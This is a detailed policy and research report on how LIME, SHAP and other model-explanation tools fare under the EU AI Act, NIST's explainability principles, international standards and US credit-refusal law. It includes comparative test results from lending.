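LIME does even worse under Articles 13 and 14, scoring 0.30 against 0.84 for SHAP. The lowest rating is 1 out of 5, so a method with none of the required properties would still score 0.20. LIME has the lowest rating for robustness.

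LIME's low marks are in line with what the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute wrote in 2020. SHAP's perfect marks for faithfulness are harder to accept. Sovrano and colleagues limit those marks to exact Shapley values, which companies rarely have, and the theoretical papers of 2023 had shown that even exact values can mislead. If SHAP's two faithfulness ratings were 3 instead of 5, its total for Article 86 would be 0.67, level with DiCE and just behind Anchors.

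The authors found that their ranking held when they shifted the legal weights by up to 0.2. They did not vary the ratings themselves, which are more doubtful, and they did not try the methods on a working system or show an explanation to an applicant or a judge. They caution that the scores do not prove compliance and are meaningful only relative to the other methods on the list. A bank could reasonably use the ranking to decide which tool to look at first, but not to determine whether a score of 0.80 is enough.

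They advise keeping SHAP or a similar method as the evidence in the technical file and turning the results into simple rules for readers. An applicant would then receive a summary of an estimate of what the model did, and the estimate and the summary could each leave out something she needs to contest the decision.

### Which duties apply now

Parliament and Council postponed much of the Act in the summer of 2026, a few days before the high-risk rules were due to start. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives delayed standards and missing national authorities as the reasons. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the regulation took about nine months to become law and did not change the Act's core obligations.

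| Duty | Start |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI, and duties on staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 50: telling people that they are dealing with AI, and marking generated content | 2 August 2026 (2 December 2026 for marking by generators already on the market) |
| Article 86: right to explanation | 2 August 2026, with doubts about its effect |
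| Articles 13 and 14 for systems listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 14 for systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Article 50 does not impose a duty to explain, though it is easily mistaken for one because its subject is transparency. A chatbot can comply with the part of the article that covers it by disclosing that it is a chatbot, without explaining its answers. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) points out that the article applies whether or not a system is high-risk.

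The legislators also relaxed the literacy duty. Companies must now take measures to help their staff develop a sufficient understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that they have it. The separate duty to assign human oversight to competent, trained people has been delayed until December 2027. Until then, the Act does little to ensure that the employee who reads an explanation chart can interpret it.

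The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but the right to explanation is in Article 86, which belongs to Chapter IX. Before the change, both artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* and a consumer manual from Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) gave the right's starting date as 2 August 2026. The European Union's amending regulation does not alter that date, so on a plain reading the right already applies.

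A bank's lawyer could answer that Article 86 covers "high-risk" systems, and that Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is in the postponed part. The applicant could reply that Annex III lists credit scoring by name, and that the legislators did not mention Article 86 when they spelled out what they were postponing.

The bank's other answer is better. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start only if the design of those systems later changes significantly. "Operators" includes deployers such as the bank, and every system in use today will have been on the market before the rules start in December 2027. Read literally, the clause means that Article 86 binds nobody for now and will not cover systems without such changes afterwards either, although public authorities must comply by August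 2030. However, the recital on the grace period discusses additional obligations and certification for further units of the same model, which sounds like relief for manufacturers. Courts also usually try to avoid readings that leave an article with no effect on the day it starts to apply.

Even if the applicant won that argument, she might not know there was anything to ask about. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them, but this is one of the duties with a grace period (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). For now, someone refused a loan in the EU has a much firmer claim under Article 15 of the GDPR, if the lender relied heavily enough on the automated score.

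## Standards bodies and official toolkits

The EU postponed Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act partly because the technical standards meant to support them were late. Standards bodies turn broad duties into definitions and tests, so they could give LIME or SHAP an official role that legislators had not given them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) left the clearest record of this work because it published the comments on its draft report on explainable AI alongside the final text.

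### Four principles

NIST published the draft in August 2020. It hoped to start a conversation about "what we should expect of our decision-making devices", as NIST put it in the announcement. NIST does not regulate companies, and nobody has to follow the report. The final version, by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in September 2021. Under its principles, an explainable system should meet these conditions:

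- **Explanation:** it supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or its processes. The reasons can be wrong or unintelligible and still meet this condition.
- **Meaningful:** the people for whom the explanation is intended can understand it.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how the system works. This is faithfulness under another name.
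- **Knowledge limits:** the system works only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough. If somebody shows a bird classifier a picture of an apple, it should reply that it can't find a bird.

A lender that runs SHAP meets NIST's first condition and could meet the second by putting the result into plain words. But SHAP can't confirm that its explanations are faithful to the model, and it would explain the score of an applicant unlike anyone in the training data just as it would anyone else's. NIST was therefore asking for more than the tools could provide.

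The four principles report is NISTIR 8312, which reviews of the field sometimes confuse with NISTIR 8367. According to NIST, NISTIR 8367 is *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, which David Broniatowski published in April 2021. He also co-wrote the four principles report, which may explain the confusion.

### What NIST wrote about LIME and SHAP

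NIST's draft described LIME and SHAP and had a section on attacks that make explanations misleading. Cynthia Rudin, who had argued for interpretable models since 2018, objected on 2 September 2020 to its emphasis on explaining black boxes. Rudin (2020) wrote that the draft treated interpretable models as an afterthought, although they have a much longer history. She thought people should use LIME only for low-stakes decisions, and asked NIST to warn readers that a model that imitates another is an approximation, not an explanation.

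Her example was COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had approximated it with a linear model, found that the approximation depended on race, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replied that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, so a linear approximation could depend on race even if COMPAS did not. This is the same mistake as in her invented example of the defendant, but this one shaped a public argument about a system that courts were using.

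NIST had also misreported her work by writing that she wanted to avoid deep neural networks for high-stakes decisions, when she had recommended interpretable neural networks for images. Phillips and colleagues corrected this, taking one sentence almost word for word from her comments. They did not add the warning about LIME.

In their brief account of SHAP, they mention that it compares each feature's value with "a default value", but not that a different default can change which feature ranks first, as it did for the refused loan applicant. Kumar and colleagues had published their criticism of Shapley values eighteen months before the final report.

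Phillips and colleagues covered deliberate deception more thoroughly. They described the attack by Slack and colleagues and "fairwashing", in which someone builds readable models that imitate an unfair black box but look much fairer, then presents them as the explanation. The consultancy PwC (2020) had commented on the fairwashing example, so it was already in the draft.

NIST's summary of the saliency research is less reliable. According to NIST, Kindermans and colleagues found that a small change to an image could greatly change the model's output. In that experiment, the output stayed the same and only the explanation changed. A reader could conclude that the model was unstable, but the researchers had shown a fault in the explanation method.

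NIST noted in both versions that a dishonest company could fool the explanation tools. It gave much less attention to the possibility that an honest company could get different reasons depending on which reasonable settings it chose.

### What the commenters asked for

NIST's *Comments Received on Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* lists more than 50 replies from banks, insurers, technology companies, campaigners and individuals. Most of the large companies praised the principles but asked NIST to apply them to fewer systems.

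Google (2020) objected to an apparent assumption that every AI system needs an explanation, pointing out that people who dislike a film recommendation can scroll past it. It accepted that riskier systems, such as those reviewing loan applications, might have to follow the principles more literally. Google also opposed the draft's call for evidence or reasons "for all outputs". It suggested that a general description of a system might sometimes be more useful, and recommended its own Model Cards, short documents that describe a model's purpose and limits.

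Its strongest argument was about GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights that OpenAI had released that year. An accurate explanation of how those weights produced one answer would be incomprehensible, and a simplified one might fail a strict test of accuracy. Two of NIST's principles therefore conflict, but this is much less of a problem for a credit model that uses 30 facts.

In *IBM Response to Draft NISTIR 8312* (2020), Christina Montgomery and Francesca Rossi, a former member of the EU's expert group, asked NIST to point readers to particular tools, including IBM's AI Explainability 360. They wanted more detailed explanations for high-impact systems and possibly none for low-risk ones. They also wanted NIST to sort its audience into providers, owners and users of AI.

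Microsoft (2020) preferred to discuss "transparency", treating explainability as one part of it alongside record-keeping and open communication. It considered universal measures of an explanation's accuracy "impractical" because situations differ so much. Like IBM, it promoted its own software, InterpretML, and it noted that the inventors of LIME and SHAP now worked at Microsoft. In the letter, Microsoft said its researchers were studying how data scientists use such tools, but it did not mention the discouraging results that Kaur and colleagues had published that April.

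PwC was the most frank about SHAP, describing it and other methods as "rough approximations". It warned that the accuracy principle would be hard to meet in practice, especially for companies that constantly retrain their models. It also asked NIST to name the affected party as a group whose needs count. Few of the companies' letters paid much attention to this group.

Andrew Clark of Monitaur wrote that a trustworthy model needs an audit by an objective party (Clark, 2020). Monitaur sells software for governing AI, so it had a commercial reason to hold this view, but Bordt and colleagues later reached a similar view about outside testing.

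The trade bodies made many of the same points as their members. ITI (2020), which represents large technology companies, asked NIST to call the principles "attributes", because policymakers might treat a principle as final. It also asked NIST to state that nobody should yet use them to test or certify products. BSA (2020), whose members include IBM and Microsoft, recommended both companies' toolkits as examples of good work, and asked NIST to remove the requirement to give a reason "for each output".

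Bradley (2020), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, suggested that the market could often decide whether a product needs an explanation. He agreed with ITI that NIST should not write that a principle "obligates" AI systems to do anything. The Chamber and ITI also recommended counterfactual explanations in almost identical sentences, so the two replies were probably not independent.

The engineers' association IEEE was more critical. It had expected NIST to show how to measure explanations, and found the principles "at times overlapping, inconsistent, and ill-defined" (IEEE, 2020). It proposed that every system be able to give five types of explanation: rationale, responsibility, data, safety and impact. These have nearly the same names as five of the six types in the British guidance, and IEEE's descriptions follow the British ones closely, though IEEE did not credit them there.

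David Leslie, who co-wrote the British guidance, emailed NIST a copy on 20 August 2020 and asked whether NIST had left it out by oversight or by choice (Leslie, 2020). He thought it might have "expanded and enriched" NIST's point of view. Aaron Roth of the University of Maryland suggested that NIST recognise that an AI system's output may be an action, such as a car's turn, and add a fifth principle, "verifiability", for checking, before a system runs, how it might behave (Roth, 2020).

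### What NIST changed

| Request | Who asked | Final report, September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept that some systems need no explanation | Google, Montgomery and Rossi, ITI, BSA, Bradley | Yes |
| Stop asking for a reason for every output | Google, BSA | Yes: "outputs and/or processes" |
| Remove "obligates" | ITI, Bradley | Yes |
| Discuss the British guidance | Leslie | Yes |
| Count an action as an output | Roth | Yes |
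| Match the explanation to the system's risk | Google, Montgomery and Rossi, Microsoft, PwC and the trade bodies | Only in part |
| Recommend particular toolkits | Montgomery and Rossi | No recommendation in the body of the report |
| Make transparency the subject | Microsoft | No |
| Say "attributes" instead of "principles" | ITI | No |
| Discuss the EU expert group's work | BSA | No |
| Call for audits by an objective party | Clark | No |
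| Add a principle of verifiability | Roth | No |
| Warn specifically against relying on LIME | Rudin | No |

The change in the explanation principle's wording matters most to applicants who are refused a loan. The draft would have required the lender's system to give a reason for each refusal, but a lender can meet the final version by describing how the system works, and that description may be the same for every customer. The accuracy principle also allows this, since an explanation may reflect the reason for the output "and/or" the system's process.

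Google and BSA had asked for this change, but the replies do not prove that the companies caused it. Phillips and colleagues define "process" as the procedures, design and workflow behind a system. Their definition refers to the British guidance, which distinguishes explanations of a process from explanations of an outcome. The British authors had intended the two kinds to complement each other, but NIST made them alternatives, a result the companies would have welcomed more than Leslie would.

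NIST's response on risk gave less support than it appears to the companies' argument that low-risk systems should need less explanation. Phillips and colleagues added a section on risk, but devoted it to the dangers that explanations themselves create, such as exposing trade secrets or misleading a judge. They wrote that "not all AI systems may require explanations" but did not identify which ones do.

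NIST also kept the accuracy principle, despite PwC's warning that companies would struggle to meet it. NIST acknowledged that researchers were still developing ways to measure explanation accuracy. One method it described deletes the pixels an explanation ranks as most important and checks how much the model's score falls. Another removes important features, retrains the model and measures how much worse it performs. Neither method gives a bank a threshold for deciding whether an explanation is accurate enough.

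Some small requests changed only one part of the report. Clark had complained that the draft listed "bias" among the properties of a trustworthy system, when it presumably meant a lack of bias. The final report's summary uses "mitigation of harmful bias", but its introduction still lists bias alongside reliability and accountability.

The industry replies seemed more comfortable with the report's comparison of machines with people. Phillips and colleagues found that people explain their own decisions badly. In experiments on "choice blindness", participants gave reasons for choices they had never made. IBM and BSA used the comparison to argue that machines should not have to meet standards that people cannot. IEEE objected that NIST had cited almost only evidence of human failure and ignored research showing that people can explain decisions accurately in some settings, including legal practice.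 It suggested rewriting or deleting the section, but NIST kept the comparison.

The record fits the account that officials asked for something other than a tool's output. It also suggests that they may have preferred documentation because they understood the tools' limits, or because companies found it easier to supply. Both reasons could apply to NIST. Either way, Nannini and colleagues found that the effect on NIST's own later work was small.

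### International and European standards

ISO and IEC, the main international standards organisations, began with a survey of ways to build trust in AI, including transparency and explainability, published in May 2020 as technical report ISO/IEC TR 24028. The report helps committees use the same terms, but as a technical report it sets no requirements for companies to meet, and it expressly excludes setting levels of trustworthiness.

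ISO/IEC TS 6254 is closer to a guide to tools. It describes methods for explaining machine learning models and AI systems, and discusses which ones suit the aims of different people, from developers to end users, at different stages of a system's life. It does not set a threshold for how faithful an explanation must be. It was published in 2025, more than four years after the Commission proposed the AI Act.

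IEEE had told NIST that principles should be measurable, and it tried to make transparency measurable in its own standard for autonomous systems, IEEE 7001-2021. The standard sets levels of transparency for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. For users, a low level requires material such as a manual with example scenarios. At a higher level, users can ask for a brief explanation of what the system has just done, and at a still higher level they can ask what it would do in a given situation.

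An inspector can check whether a system has these functions, which makes IEEE 7001 more testable than NIST's principles. But a system can have a button that explains its last decision and still give a false explanation. If a lender connected the button to LIME, the lender would still need another way to check LIME's explanation.

The European standards matter more legally, because a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law, though only after the European Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards supporting the AI Act on ten topics, including transparency and human oversight. Their joint committee on AI covered logging, transparency and human oversight in one draft, prEN 18229-1.

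The Commission originally wanted the work finished by April 2025. The standards for high-risk systems were still not ready in the summer of 2026.

The final standard could give explanation software a role that the Act does not. If the standard specified feature attribution, most providers would probably use it to obtain the presumption of conformity. A committee of engineers would then have decided a question that legislators left open. If the standard required only instructions and training, the Act would depend mainly on documents.

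### Toolkits that governments promote

Some governments have gone further than the standards bodies and put explanation software into products. Singapore's AI Verify, a government-backed testing toolkit launched in 2022, uses SHAP to test explainability. This is the most direct official use of either tool in this history, although it came too late to shape the European and British documents.

The World Privacy Forum, an American research group, examined 18 such governance tools from governments and international organisations in *Risky Analysis* (2023). It counted guidance, checklists and assessment frameworks as tools, as well as software. Seven of the 18 mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three methods that the Forum considered faulty: LIME, SHAP and the four-fifths rule. The four-fifths rule is a rough American test for discrimination in hiring that compares the rates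 at which employers select people from different groups.

At most seven could therefore have relied on LIME or SHAP, and the number may be lower because some may have qualified only through the hiring rule. A document that only mentions SHAP also counts the same as a toolkit that runs it.

The group mainly objected that governments were recommending the methods for purposes they did not suit, often without mentioning the published criticism. It compared this with doctors prescribing a medicine "off-label", for a condition it was not approved to treat. It also found too little checking of the governance tools, and wanted governments to test and document them before promoting them.

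Its comparison is a little generous to LIME and SHAP, since nobody had approved either for any purpose. But it reflects a real difference between these toolkits and the British guidance, which described each method's weaknesses in the same document that allowed its use. The attack by Slack and colleagues was four years old by December 2023, so officials who still recommended LIME or SHAP without a warning had had time to learn of it.

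## Credit decisions in the United States as a comparison

NIST could only advise American companies to explain their AI systems, but the law had required American lenders to explain credit refusals since the 1970s. Lending therefore shows how explanation tools fared where the legal requirement clearly existed before they did.

### Reason codes

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating, and in 1976 it required them to tell refused applicants why. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), an American regulator, explains in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that the Senate expected this requirement to make lenders less likely to discriminate and to let applicants correct mistakes and learn how to improve their credit.

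Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender may not simply tick the closest phrase on the official sample form. American law therefore required explanations to be faithful long before computer scientists tested whether explanation software was.

The duty is narrow in other ways. Regulators discourage lenders from giving more than four reasons, and a lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender may list "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see how a car's age relates to repaying a loan.

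Credit score makers such as FICO met the duty with reason codes, each standing for a stock phrase like "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested". *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) describes how the lender first works out which facts hurt the applicant most, then translates them into phrases.

In 1982, regulators published example methods for comparing an applicant's points on each fact in a scorecard with an average. A lender can use the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or the average for all applicants.

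| Fact | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 20 | 38 | 18 | 32 | 12 |
| Income | 25 | 30 | 5 | 42 | 17 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 35 | 5 | 40 | 10 |

The main reason for the decision is her payment record under the first comparison and her income under the second, and the lender may use either comparison. On a scorecard that only adds up points, these shortfalls equal the shares SHAP would assign if it filled in missing facts from the same group of people. SHAP extended this old practice to models that have no points to read off, and its results still depend on the reference group.

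### Merrill's testimony

Douglas Merrill, a former chief information officer of Google, ran ZestFinance, which sold lenders machine learning software and its own explanation method, ZAML. In his *Testimony to the House Committee on Financial Services AI Task Force* (2019), he said of the methods for understanding how models make decisions, "Most don't actually work." He submitted two company papers as evidence.

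One paper reports a test on 39,088 loans from Lending Club, an online loan marketplace. ZestFinance trained a neural network to predict which borrowers would repay, and explained its results with LIME, ZAML and permutation importance, which shuffles one column of the data at a time to see how much the model depends on it. The loan variants that LIME generated could have negative incomes, or instalments unrelated to the size of the loan. LIME's explanations repeatedly listed the same two facts, the interest rate and a flag for public records. When ZestFinance changed the fact that LIME ranked first, the model's score barely changed.

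ZestFinance was evaluating its own method, and permutation importance beat ZAML on that last measure. The company replied that the measure was essentially the procedure permutation importance uses. Its complaint about unrealistic variants is sound, though, and Slack and colleagues exploited the same weakness later that year to hide discrimination.

The other paper, an essay against "just" using SHAP, argues that the main reason given for a refusal can depend on which number is explained. A credit model produces a raw number, and the lender converts this into a score that ranks applicants. ZestFinance described a real car loan applicant whose main reason for refusal was bankruptcies when SHAP divided up the raw number, but credit inquiries when the company explained the converted score. Such a conversion can change the size of each fact's share, but it can change the order of the shares only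 when there are three or more facts.

The essay also stated that SHAP could not explain most kinds of model. At most, that was true of the fast version for decision trees, because Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper included a version that needs only a model's inputs and outputs.

Merrill asked Congress to encourage regulators to set high standards for developing, validating and monitoring models, rather than pass a new law. He attached suggestions from his company, ZestFinance, for applying the existing banking guidance. The company suggested rejecting LIME and permutation importance, and accepting methods that analyse a model's internal mathematics without subjective judgement. It described its own ZAML software in much the same terms.

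His papers also overstated the law, saying that American notices must give reasons a consumer can act on and that the GDPR grants a "right to explanation". Regulation B requires the actual reasons, whether or not the applicant can act on them, and lawyers were still disputing in 2019 whether the GDPR grants such a right. FICO's Zoldi had overstated the GDPR in a similar way two years earlier.

At the same hearing, Bonnie Buchanan, a finance professor at the University of Surrey, took a stricter view and said lenders must avoid black-box models completely, according to SIFMA's *House Financial Services Committee Task Force Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*.

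Another lender, Upstart, had already approached the CFPB directly in its early days. Upstart uses machine learning to approve loans, and in 2017 the CFPB issued it the first "no-action letter", a statement that the regulator does not intend to act against a practice. The CFPB later published highlights from what Upstart had told it. This is firmer evidence of a company informing a regulator than anything in the European record, but it concerns a whole lending model rather than an explanation tool.

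### FICO's competition

FICO ran its Explainable Machine Learning Challenge in 2018 with Google and several universities. FICO released anonymised data on people who had applied for home equity credit lines, which are loans secured on a house. Entrants had to predict who would fall behind on payments and explain the predictions. The organisers expected post-hoc explanations.

Rudin's team decided that the data did not need a black box. The team entered a readable model that sorted the facts into ten groups, gave each group a small score and combined the scores into one estimate of risk. The team reported that this model was about as accurate as the best black boxes it could build. Researchers at IBM won first prize with an entry that also relied on short, readable rules, and FICO gave Rudin's team a separate recognition award.

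The competition was designed to showcase post-hoc explanation, but it honoured two teams that had largely done without it. The result supports Rudin's claim for data like this, which consists of about two dozen facts, each with a plain meaning.

It is less clear that the claim holds with more data. Blattner and colleagues trained models on 652 facts from credit records. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who did not, an ensemble of decision trees ranked the defaulter as riskier 87% of the time, against 82% for a logistic regression with 44 facts. But the researchers did not try to build the best readable model, so the gap may overstate how much accuracy is lost by using one.

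### The regulator's two statements

The CFPB encouraged the tool makers in *Innovation spotlight*, a blog post that Orrick's *CFPB seeking innovation in adverse action notices when using artificial intelligence* (2020) dates to 7 July 2020. The bureau noted that industry was developing tools "to accurately explain complex AI decisions" and said these "hold great promise" for meeting the notice rules. It also offered lenders trial programmes with some legal protection.

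In the same post, the CFPB said it wanted to explore the accuracy of explanation methods and whether the 1982 examples suited current models. So its staff knew that the tools' accuracy was unsettled, and they expected improvement. They did not mention the attack by Slack and colleagues, which was then eight months old.

The circular of May 2022 was much stricter. It stated that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that a lender cannot defend itself by saying it does not understand its own model. The sentence about explanation software is in an endnote, which states that post-hoc explanations "approximate models" and that lenders must be able to validate the approximations, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models".

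This official statement of what the law requires is close to Rudin's objection. It also goes further than the British guidance, which recommended that organisations acknowledge that such tools give an incomplete picture.

We can't attribute the change to better knowledge alone. Goodwin's *CFPB Says Creditors Must Provide Reasons For Taking Adverse Action* (2022) contrasts the circular's tone with that of the 2020 post, which appeared under the previous administration. The circular cites statutes and court cases but no research on explanation tools. The CFPB added a notice to the post calling the post's account of the rules "incomplete".

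The circular did not specify how a lender should validate an explanation. JD Supra's *CFPB issues new circular on application of ECOA adverse action notice requirements* criticizes it for giving lenders no guidance on how to comply. The criticism was fair, because the 2020 post had raised this question and two years later the CFPB enforced the duty without answering it.

The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. The duty to explain a refusal comes from the Act and Regulation B, which the withdrawal did not change, so in 2026 a lender must still give a refused applicant specific and accurate reasons, whatever model it uses. The withdrawal removed only the regulator's stated view that lenders must be able to check a post-hoc explanation. An applicant's lawyer could still argue that the accuracy requirement makes such checks necessary.

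### Testing the commercial tools

A month before the circular, FinRegLab (2022), a non-profit research organisation, and researchers at Stanford's business school published an evaluation of explanation software sold to lenders. The July 2023 version covers seven companies: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI (formerly ZestFinance). The funders included JPMorgan Chase and a Mastercard foundation. Blattner and colleagues masked the companies' names in the results, so readers cannot tell how Zest AI performed.

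The study used about 650,000 records from one of the three national credit bureaus, covering people who had applied for credit cards in 2011 and 2012. Its two simple models were trained on 44 facts about each applicant, and its two complex models, a neural network and an ensemble of decision trees, were trained on all 652. The study then selected 3,000 applicants whom the ensemble gave more than a 10% risk of default and treated them as if they had been refused credit.

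Each tool had to name the four facts that counted most against each applicant. Five companies did this, and the study also included free versions of LIME and SHAP. Six of the nine entries used SHAP and three used LIME.

Nobody knows the true reasons for a complex model's answer, so the researchers tested faithfulness indirectly:

- **Matching:** they looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four named facts. If the model would have accepted that person, something else must have mattered in the refusal.
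- **Changing:** they improved the four facts and measured how far the predicted risk fell.

They ran both tests on four randomly chosen facts as well, to see whether a tool did better than chance.

| Model and source of the four facts | Matching applicants the model would accept | Change in predicted risk of default |
|---|---|---|
| Complex models, SHAP | 4% | −4 points |
| Complex models, LIME | 28% | +1 point |
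| Complex models, random facts | 33% | 0 points |
| Logistic regression, SHAP | 9% | −7 points |
| Logistic regression, LIME | 18% | −12 points |
| Logistic regression, random facts | 27% | +1 point |

SHAP clearly beat LIME on the complex models, where LIME was little better than chance. LIME won the second test on logistic regression, probably because its linear approximation suits a nearly linear model. Logistic regression is also the model that least needs explanation software, since anyone can read its weights.

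The SHAP figures in the table come from the four entries that ranked facts by how much they raised the applicant's risk. The other two ranked facts by the size of their effect in either direction, so a fact that had helped the applicant could appear among the reasons for refusal. With one of these two, the model would have accepted 24% of the matching applicants. This one setting separated a good tool from a poor one, although a lender would have seen both described as SHAP.

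The free versions did about as well as the companies' products. This result weakens Merrill's warning against off-the-shelf SHAP, at least for choosing four facts.

Tools that passed the tests still disagreed. On the complex models, pairs of the four good SHAP entries shared on average only 1.8 of their four facts, and pairs of LIME entries shared 0.3. Blattner and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between good tools to closely related facts, such as payments 30 and 60 days late. Their figures support this only in part. When they sorted the facts into 14 kinds, agreement rose to 2.25 out of four. It reached 3.1 when they used four very broad categories, such as "mortgage" and "credit card", but an applicant learns little from a reason that broad.

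The tools did worse when the researchers asked what a refused applicant could change within a year to be accepted. For the logistic regression, the companies suggested eight changes on average, enough to get 80% of applicants accepted. For the neural network, they suggested 137 on average, enough for 27%. The most successful tool got 73% accepted by proposing 538 changes per person, too many for anyone to follow. For roughly a third of the applicants, the suggested changes included none of the facts that the same company had named as reasons for refusal.

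Explanations were also a poor guide to reducing discrimination. Some tools found facts linked to the gap in results between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, but removing the few most important of these barely narrowed the gap and made the model less accurate. Software that searched automatically for fairer models did better.

The study did not cover the letters that applicants receive. The credit bureau had hidden the names of some facts, and few of the companies offered to turn facts into reason codes, so the researchers could not test whether the phrases in those letters were accurate or whether anyone understood them.

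### How far the comparison with Europe holds

The American case fits the account in which the law led better than any European case does. In its paper, ZestFinance attributes the dominance of logistic regression in lending to the legal need for explanations. That duty had limited which models lenders dared to use, and explanation software then appeared to offer a way to lift the limit. Even so, the regulator's 2020 post shows that officials placed hopes in tools whose accuracy they knew to be unsettled, although the duty itself was old and well understood.

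The United States also settled early what counts as a reason for a credit decision. The 1982 examples showed lenders which comparisons were acceptable, so a lender using SHAP could fit it into an existing practice. The GDPR's "meaningful information about the logic involved" came with no such examples, which left more room for software to define the phrase. European standards bodies could publish approved reference groups too. This would narrow a bank's choice of reasons, though the scorecard above shows that even two approved groups can give different answers.

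The test results carry over less well. Each column in a credit record means something, so a researcher can match two people on four columns. Matching two X-rays on four pixels would make little sense, and Europe's high-risk rules cover medical devices and recruitment as well as loans.

The duties also differ. SHAP did best at picking four facts, which is nearly all an American notice requires. The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment requires more, and the American tools were weakest at a task resembling the counterfactual that the Court of Justice suggested. Their task was harder, however, because they had to find changes a person could make within a year, whereas the Court asked only what difference a change would have made.
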